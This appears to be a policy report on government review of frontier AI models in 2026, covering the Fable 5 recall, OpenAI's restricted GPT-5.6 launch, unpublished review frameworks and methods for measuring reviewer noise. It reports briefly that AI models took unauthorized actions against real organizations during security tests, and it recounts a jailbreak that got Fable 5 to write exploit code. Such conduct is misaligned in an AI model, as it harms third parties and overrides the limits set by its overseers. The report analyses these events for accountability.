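# Inconsistent Treatment of AI Developers in Frontier Model Review

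## How frontier model review works

In frontier model review, governments examine the most capable AI models before or soon after developers release them. Officials test whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. Their findings can affect when the developer sells the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes for this work in late 2023, and for most of the time since, the institutes' findings were only advisory. In 2026, however, US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its newly released Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to a small group first. When a government can keep a product off the market, it matters whether a different reviewer would have made the same decision and whether a rival with a similar model would have been treated the same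 way.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. A model can therefore stop counting as a frontier model when newer ones surpass it. A review regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures by which a government examines frontier models and acts on what it finds. The central step is the capability review, which examines what a model can do in dangerous areas such as hacking or biology and ends in a judgment about release. A hold is a decision that delays, restricts or withdraws a model. Holds vary greatly in severity, since the term covers both a two-week postponement and a forced withdrawal.

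### The steps of a review

The American process of 2026 makes a good example, since almost every step in it leaves room for somebody's judgment.

Review starts with deciding whether a model is covered. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, coverage depends only on how well a model can hack. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer first chooses whether to submit a model for a determination. Officials run a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines what counts as a "covered frontier model" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the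 order leaves the key term undefined, and that coverage will have gaps if major developers don't participate.

The government then needs access to the model. The order provides for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it ahead of the public. News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, which leaves out the weeks that the partners' early access can add. The developer also has some choice over which version it hands over. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), frequently receives versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a May 2026 announcement from its parent agency, NIST. A model without its safeguards will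 do things in a test that the public version would refuse to do. Developers may not always supply such versions, so two companies' models may reach the testers with different levels of safeguards.

The testers then have to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because a model that fails a hacking task on its first try may succeed once testers give it software tools, better prompts and enough computing power for a hundred more tries. The testers decide when they have tried hard enough, but they have a few weeks at most and will sometimes stop because time is up.

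Which tests they run depends on which agency is testing. CAISI's mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The NSA's classified benchmark deals with cyber capabilities alone. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may join CAISI's work through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. (The longer name in that title is CAISI's current one. It probably stems from an order of September 29, 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. The center did nearly all its published work under the older name.)

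Reviewers need to compare a model's scores with a threshold, meaning the level of capability or risk at which they should impose a hold. The American order doesn't set a level at which a model should stay off the market, or name the official who would decide that. It does use the word "threshold", but for the level above which a model becomes covered. The framework that agencies wrote under the order may fill these gaps, but the White House has not published it.

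Officials can respond to a worrying result by asking for stronger safeguards or a first release to a few vetted customers, rather than refusing release. Under the order, the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, but the order contains no criteria for that choice. Conner objects that an administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other. This is hypothetical, but nothing in the public text would prevent it.

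Formally, the developer then decides when to release the model. In practice, senior officials weigh in, including some outside the testing process. Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is not directly responsible for AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). CAISI's agreements also provide for assessment after deployment, and the hold on Fable 5 came when customers were already using the model.

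### Who can stop a release

As of December 2026, the European Union's regime is the only one in force that combines testing with the legal power to take a model off the market. The American and British testing bodies advise, and California requires disclosure. The US government can also block a release, and has done so, but it uses export controls, which do not depend on any capability review.

CAISI evaluates models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in the May 2026 announcement, bringing the total to five. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the two older agreements continue in updated form. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that no one outside the developer had seen. It can report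 its findings to the developer and the rest of the government, but it has no further power. Its responsibilities are not set out in statute, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes, so an administration can expand or reduce them at will.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Commerce Department also removed the May announcement from its website without explanation, The Next Web reported in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. At first, CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models that came out after the pause, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. By November, the center had stopped publishing research and had no permanent head, according to Burke (2026) in *Staff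 at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told Burke that the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people Burke describes see a risk of politicized findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

Executive Order 14409 set up a second track alongside CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead it, and CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so developers cannot use it as grounds to sue. Agencies had 60 days to write the voluntary framework. In early August, a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.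 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In October, Conner (2026) still listed the range of covered models as unknown in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. In November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

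Section 3(c) of the order is a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy site, published an argument that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The disclaimer is accurate about the order, but the government has other ways to restrict models. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

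Whether the combination amounts to licensing is disputed. Conner thinks it does, because a company that has watched a rival lose its product will treat a government request as a command. The Center for American Progress is a critic of this administration, and the case rests on one forced withdrawal and one request that OpenAI accepted two weeks later, which is weak evidence of a standing permit system. Conner also grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Transformer's opinion piece *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes a narrower complaint that seems harder to answer, which is that no formal test or agreed threshold lay behind the withdrawal. If so, officials can impose a hold without waiting for the separate officials who measure capabilities.

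More senior officials have since become involved. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A month earlier he had asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. Burke reports that the administration has not explained how it will check that they do.

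Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power to demand a model or delay a release, so it tests models by agreement with their developers, and its influence depends on the quality of that testing. By Burke's figures, its budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that its American counterpart, CAISI, receives. The two sometimes test models together. In July 2026 they examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The finding put no restriction on Moonshot, though Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited it in a letter to the commerce secretary.

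The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, and may argue that its model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

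None of this requires approval before release. But the AI Office, the Commission unit responsible for this work, can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has wide discretion here as well, since the law requires such measures to be "necessary and appropriate".

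California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also notify the state's emergency services office of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. No official examines the model, and each developer chooses its own risk thresholds, so two companies can lawfully set different ones.

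### Two kinds of variation

Reviewer-to-reviewer variation occurs when review teams disagree about the same model. One team may conclude that the model can run a serious cyberattack while another, with the same access, concludes that it cannot. Or both may agree on what the model can do, but only one would hold back its release. This could easily happen in the United States, where a CAISI team and an NSA team may examine the same model with different tests, and where CAISI has had three heads since April 2026, including an acting one. Hardly anyone has been able to observe such disagreement directly, because governments rarely have two teams judge a model independently and publish both results. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was a sensible use of scarce testers, but it does not show whether the two institutes would have agreed if they had worked separately.

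Firm-to-firm variation is different treatment of developers whose models are comparable. Even a single, consistent reviewer can produce it if some companies start with an advantage. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details of the American framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Knowing roughly where the threshold lies helps a company prepare for review and avoid an unexpected hold on its release. Unequal outcomes alone do not establish unfairness, however, because a developer with stronger safeguards or tighter security may deserve a quicker release than a rival whose model is equally good at hacking.

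When there are few models to review, differences between reviewers can easily look like favoritism toward a developer. Suppose one reviewer holds four models in ten and another holds one in ten, and neither cares who built them. If Anthropic's model goes to the first reviewer and Google's to the second, Anthropic's may well be held while Google's is not. Over hundreds of cases, chance differences in who reviews each company's models would even out, but they may not here because each leading developer releases only a handful of frontier models a year.

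Either kind does serious harm because leads in AI are short. Khanna's letter mentions estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to six months. By those estimates, a 30-day delay uses up between a sixth and a third of the lead, and the gaps among the top American developers are probably smaller. Holding one company's model but not its rival's can therefore decide which company customers build on. The opposite error harms the public. A lenient reviewer may pass a dangerous model that a stricter one would have stopped, and if the developer has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, a later hold can't recover the copies.

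## How developers were treated in 2026

The public knows of two cases in 2026 in which the US government held back an American company's frontier models. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their release, and two weeks later officials got OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. For most other leading models there is little or no public information about what the reviewers found or asked for.

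### Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the June order came. It had refused to drop contract terms that limited the Defense Department's use of its Claude models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it usually applies to foreign adversaries. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) dates the designation to February, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* dates it to March. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The litigation was continuing in late June, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*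 (2026).

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the release, the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for ways around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

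The export control order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned more and described it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work that many weaker models could do. It ran the exploit task on eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small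 Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense, but outsiders agreed with its conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters he found no risk in it that other public models don't also pose. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. It reports that the classifier stops the technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. It also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the basis for the recall is unclear.

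On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

The two sides negotiated the terms in private. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed them in a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarized. Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately announced that it would give officials expanded early access to its models and safeguards, lend them technical staff, and set aside computing power for their research. It is not publicly known whether the government demanded any of this. Lutnick wrote on X that the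 two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), a standard that another developer could not test its own model against.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's hold came before the launch. Chief executive Sam Altman spoke with Lutnick on June 24, and two days later the company released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed its plan at the government's request.

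Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". O'Brien also describes the customers as approved by the administration, so Altman's account is probably right. OpenAI maintained that Sol, the version it discussed in most detail, did not cross its own risk threshold, though it acknowledged that combining the model with other tools could create unforeseen risks. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

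On July 8, twelve days after the limited release, Axios, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Officials have not explained publicly what they learned in that time.

Government review went more easily for the next generation of models. OpenAI itself had paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before release because the model triggered the company's safety protocols (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). When the model came out on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the US government had reviewed it and asked for no changes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI still released the model in stages, starting with business customers, and blocked its most advanced hacking abilities.

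Officials slowed GPT-5.6 Sol but passed Astra, although Astra was more dangerous by OpenAI's own measures. Sol was below the company's threshold, while Astra had reached the level that OpenAI calls critical for cybersecurity. Astra may have had better safeguards, or reviewers may have learned a lot over the summer, but the government has given neither explanation.

Later in September, OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 over security worries, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). It is unclear whether officials had any part in that decision.

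### Google, Meta, xAI and later Anthropic models

Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and gave no date for a public release (Reuters, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*). From the outside, this looks much like the GPT-5.6 launch, but Google described the limit as its own precaution against hackers and said it was voluntarily giving the government early access (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). On that evidence, the government did not impose the limit, though Google might have restricted access before anyone asked because it had watched its rivals in June. What the government found in the model is not public.

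Even less is public about xAI and Meta. xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, and Meta attended the August meeting at which the White House presented its framework. Nothing is public about what officials found in either company's models, or about any hold on them.

The same is true of Anthropic's more recent releases. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model is generally available to paying customers, so no hold is keeping it off the market. There is no public account of a government review, but given Anthropic's promises in June, officials probably had early access.

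Security incidents over the summer make the June order harder to explain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. In one month of cybersecurity tests, Britain's institute counted 17 unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 against real people and organizations, and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the results don't describe the products customers use. Still, these actions involved real targets, which the Amazon report did not, and no publicly known hold followed.

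This account relies on what companies chose to announce and what insiders leaked. If officials privately asked a company to delay a release by a month and it agreed, outsiders would see only that the release was late.

### Differences in the rules

On August 4 the White House went through its framework with more than ten companies. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on that day's meetings, who told reporters that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Two companies with similar models could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the framework covers them, and officials could agree with both.

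"Closed-source" is clearer, and it excludes from the regime developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework explicitly leaves these models unrestricted once a developer has released them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the administration's advisers told companies that the government would not test open-weight models for the time being. That wording leaves room to include them later, for instance once they become capable enough.

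It is unclear whether the exemption helps developers of open-weight models. They avoid a review of up to 30 days, during which a company must keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit its own employees' use. But Nolan reports that some developers worry customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved, and companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit an open-weight model if they wanted to. The exemption is also odd from a safety point of view, because policymakers in Washington worry a great deal about open-weight models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American scheme couldn't make Chinese developers submit their models, but that doesn't explain why American open-weight models are exempt.

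The White House also chose which companies to brief. Sources told Axios that many developers of less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. It makes some sense to start with the companies whose models are likely to qualify, but this puts a smaller company that expects to qualify next year at a disadvantage, which is why there is a campaign to publish the document.

"Trusted partners" get early access to models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the program as a source of confusion outside the administration. It is unclear whether foreign governments can qualify. The list also affects developers, because if officials approve one company's largest customers but not another's, only the first company can earn money from its model during the review.

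In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until US agencies had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing a Politico report, quotes a senior US official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model". British testers examined Fable 5 before its June launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the British institute from shortly before the request. US agencies may have tested those models first, so neither case refutes the official. But nobody has published the policy, and it isn't known whether Google received the same request for Gemini 4 a week later.

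### The government's case

Officials had good reason to treat Fable 5 as an emergency. Anthropic had warned in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", but he granted that there was some truth in the warning. Fable 5 was built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Then Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic with no obvious wish to harm it, reported a hole in the safeguards.

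A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council. If that is accurate, officials tried persuasion first, then took a reversible step when waiting might have let attackers do irreversible damage. They lifted the controls once Anthropic had a fix. They also restrained OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the administration. Allies of the administration deny that the Pentagon dispute played any role.

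Anthropic's main rebuttal doesn't fully answer this. Its tests show that what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 was harmless, but not what a more determined attacker might have got with the same method. Officials had to decide before anyone had worked that out. Anthropic itself had written that no safeguards are likely to be perfect and that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually.

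The evidence is weak. The claim about hours of begging rests on one anonymous official, and in its statement that night Anthropic described only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and called the episode a misunderstanding. A ban on foreign nationals is also a strange response to a hacking risk, because even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals with accounts would have kept access.

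### The critics' case

Critics make two accusations, retaliation and improvisation, and the evidence for them is different.

Some evidence suggests that the Fable 5 shutdown was retaliation against Anthropic. The administration had already punished the company over its Pentagon contract terms, in a way that a judge found unconstitutional, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly disliked the company. Officials took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, then shut the model down within days over output that GPT-5.5 could match. They left GPT-5.5 on sale. Transformer concluded that outsiders could hardly tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

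The government may have been improvising, since nobody had a standard to apply. The order against Fable 5 came before agencies could have set up the classified tests that Trump had called for ten days earlier. Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for release. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS quotes. He said earlier dismissiveness about the risks had left the government without the experts it needed. It was also unclear who was in charge. Lutnick signed the order, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken Amazon's complaint; National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency,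 according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

Improvisation seems a better explanation than retaliation. If retaliation alone were the cause, Anthropic's rivals would have had an easy time, and OpenAI did not. Officials who had no standard and were alarmed by one model and then the next could easily have imposed both holds. But retaliation could still have played a part, because officials with no threshold to apply have to rely mostly on how much they trust the company, and by June this administration had very little trust in Anthropic.

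### What the length of the two holds can show

Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for twelve. The two numbers measure different things, so the extra week is not a measure of how much worse the government treated Anthropic.

In the recall, Anthropic lost a product that customers had already built into their work. During the delay to OpenAI's launch, its customers kept the models they had, and about 20 of them got the new one. A day of recall is probably much more damaging than a day of delay, so comparing the lengths of the two could understate the difference in treatment.

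The two periods also start at different points. Anthropic's nineteen days began when the order arrived. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before June 26, and the twelve days don't include any delay during those talks. The end dates depended partly on the companies. Anthropic had to train and test a new classifier, whereas OpenAI had no publicly known flaw to fix. If Anthropic's engineers had needed another week, the hold would presumably have lasted longer even if officials were no stricter.

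Even if the two holds had been of the same kind, there would be only one for each company. If officials had treated the companies exactly alike and chance alone had set the lengths, Anthropic's hold would still have been the longer one half the time. Judging whether seven days is a large gap requires knowing how much holds vary when the same officials deal with the same company, and two cases can't show that. For the same reason, equal lengths would not have proved equal treatment.

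### Four kinds of difference

The differences in treatment have several sources. Some are justified by the model, meaning that its abilities, safeguards or release status called for different handling. Others come from a rule that applies to a whole class of developers, or from an official's choice about a particular firm. The rest are unexplained, because the public evidence fits more than one of these sources. Only the first label implies that a difference is fair. The others leave that question open, since a rule can be bad and an official can have good reasons for singling out a company.

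| Difference | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 returned to everyone, Mythos 5 only to approved organizations | Justified by the model | Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards |
| Anthropic faced a recall, OpenAI a delayed launch | Justified by the model, in part | Fable 5 was already on sale; this doesn't explain the short notice or the use of export controls |
| Closed models face review, open-weight models don't | Made by a rule | The framework covers only closed-source models |
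| British testers must wait for US agencies | Made by a rule, if the official's account is right | The policy is unpublished, and its use with Google is unknown |
| The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Made by an official's choice about a firm | The label followed a dispute over one company's contract |
| Some developers got a briefing on the framework | Made by an official's choice about a firm | The White House picked whom to invite |
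| About 20 customers got GPT-5.6 early | Made by an official's choice about a firm | Officials approved customers one at a time, by unknown criteria |
| Fable 5 went offline while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale | Unexplained | Both could produce the output in Amazon's report |
| Officials held GPT-5.6 but asked for no changes to GPT-6 Astra | Unexplained | By OpenAI's own measures, Astra was the riskier model |

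The comparison between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is the most informative because it involves two companies' models and the same task. The difference in treatment would be justified by the models if officials were worried about stronger abilities that Fable 5 had behind its safeguards and GPT-5.5 lacked. If they were worried about the output itself, they should have acted against GPT-5.5 too, and they treated the models differently because of the companies that made them. A written finding from June 12 would probably show which concern officials had. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for the basis of the order before the August meeting, and the public still doesn't have an answer.

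## Measuring inconsistency between reviewers

Showing that reviewers are inconsistent requires comparing what different reviewers would do with the same model. Nobody has published such a comparison for either of the 2026 holds. Researchers have made many in other fields, including courts, insurance and scientific publishing. Some compare records of past decisions, and others ask several people to judge the same case. Past decisions are easier to study, but frontier model review produces too few of them for that method to work.

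### Bias and noise

Much of the recent work uses terms from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Suppose several reviewers score how risky a model is, and someone knows the right score. Each reviewer's error is the difference between the two. Bias is the average error, and noise is how much the errors vary around that average (their standard deviation). They combine in a simple way:

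mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A panel whose reviewers all score a model two points too high has bias but no noise, while a panel split evenly between scores two points too high and two points too low has noise but no bias. Both panels have a mean squared error of 4, so they are equally inaccurate by this measure.

Noise is harder to notice than bias because it never shows in a single decision, as Kahneman explains in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. A leaked email could in principle prove that an official held Fable 5 out of dislike for Anthropic, but no evidence about that hold alone could prove that it came from noise.

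System noise is the unwanted variation between reviewers who should be interchangeable, and it has two parts:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from some reviewers being stricter overall than others. Pattern noise comes from reviewers reacting differently to particular cases. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper on radiation oncology, illustrates level noise with a doctor who consistently marks out larger areas for treatment than another, and pattern noise with two doctors who differ only on certain kinds of tumor. Pattern noise also includes the effects of tiredness or time pressure at the time of the review.

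Suppose reviewers A, B and C each score the same four models for risk from 0 to 10.

| Reviewer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7.0 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Average | 4.33 | 5.67 | 6.33 | 7.67 | 6.0 |

The reviewers' averages differ from the overall average of 6 by −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Level noise² is the mean of the squares of these differences (0.25, 1 and 0.25), which is 0.50.

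To calculate system noise, we first find the variance of each model's three scores around that model's own average. The four variances are 1.56, 0.22, 1.56 and 0.22, and their mean is 0.89. System noise is the square root of that mean, or 0.94 points.

Pattern noise² is the remainder, 0.89 − 0.50 = 0.39. We can also calculate it directly. B scores a point above the group on average, so B's score for Model 2 would be 6.67 if B were equally strict with every model. B gave it 6, a gap of −0.67. Squaring all twelve such gaps and averaging them gives 0.39.

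(These figures describe the three reviewers themselves. An agency that treats them as a sample of a larger staff should divide by two rather than three when it calculates each model's variance, which raises system noise² to 1.33.)

The models' averages range from 4.33 to 7.67. None of that spread is noise, because reviewers are supposed to find differences between models. It is easy to count such differences as noise by mistake. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which everyone agrees on the yes-or-no labels for 100 items, yet one formula for pattern noise gives 0.49 because 60 items deserve a yes and 40 a no. The paper proposes a different formula for that reason.

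If a score of 6 or more means a hold, A holds Models 3 and 4, B holds all four, and C holds Models 2 and 4. They agree only on Model 4, even though their average disagreement is less than a point.

Correcting for strictness reduces disagreement a little. Subtracting one point from each of B's scores and adding half a point to each of A's and C's removes all the level noise. The three reviewers then also agree to release Model 1, but they still disagree on Models 2 and 3. An agency that only tells its strict reviewers to be more lenient will not remove this remaining disagreement.

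### Comparing past decisions

If an office assigns cases at random, every reviewer gets roughly the same mix over time, so any differences in their approval rates beyond chance must come from the reviewers. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) recounts how criminologists in New Jersey compared judges this way in 1932. The harshest judge sent 57.7 percent of their convicted defendants to prison, and the most lenient sent 33.6 percent.

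Assignment only has to be as good as random within a group of comparable cases. Studies of patent examiners, for example, compare examiners in the same specialist unit at about the same time.

The usual measure of leniency is the examiner's approval rate on all their other cases:

leniency for a case = approvals among the examiner's other cases ÷ number of other cases

Leaving out the case at hand matters because researchers mostly use leniency to study how a decision affects the person or company concerned, such as whether a patent makes a startup more inventive. Stronger startups are more likely to win patents, so simply comparing winners and losers would exaggerate the effect. Comparing startups that happened to draw lenient and strict examiners avoids this. But if a strong startup's own patent counts toward its examiner's leniency, the measure partly reflects the startup's strength. With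 eight cases per examiner, each case makes up an eighth of the rate. If an examiner approves four of the eight, the rate without the case at hand is 3/7, or 43 percent, for each approved application and 4/7, or 57 percent, for each rejected one.

When researchers compare examiners within units, subtracting the unit's ordinary approval rate brings back the same problem, usually in the opposite direction, because that rate includes the case at hand. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) recommends a method that estimates each examiner's leniency relative to the unit without using the case's own outcome.

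They also warn that measured leniency varies more than real leniency. If every reviewer held three models in eight over the long run, their observed hold rates would still have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points after eight cases each, from luck alone, and about 3 points after 200 cases each. In their own study of bail decisions, Chyn and colleagues kept only judges with at least 200 cases.

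More basically, approval rates can't show how often two reviewers disagree about the same case. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* shows that the rates only set a minimum and a maximum. During the US Supreme Court's 2000–2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 percent. Based on those rates alone, the two justices could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 percent of cases. Two reviewers who each approve half their cases could disagree in anywhere from none to all of them.

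Reviewers A and C above are such a pair. They have the same average score and each holds half of the four models, but they disagree on two of them. Comparing their hold rates would not reveal this disagreement.

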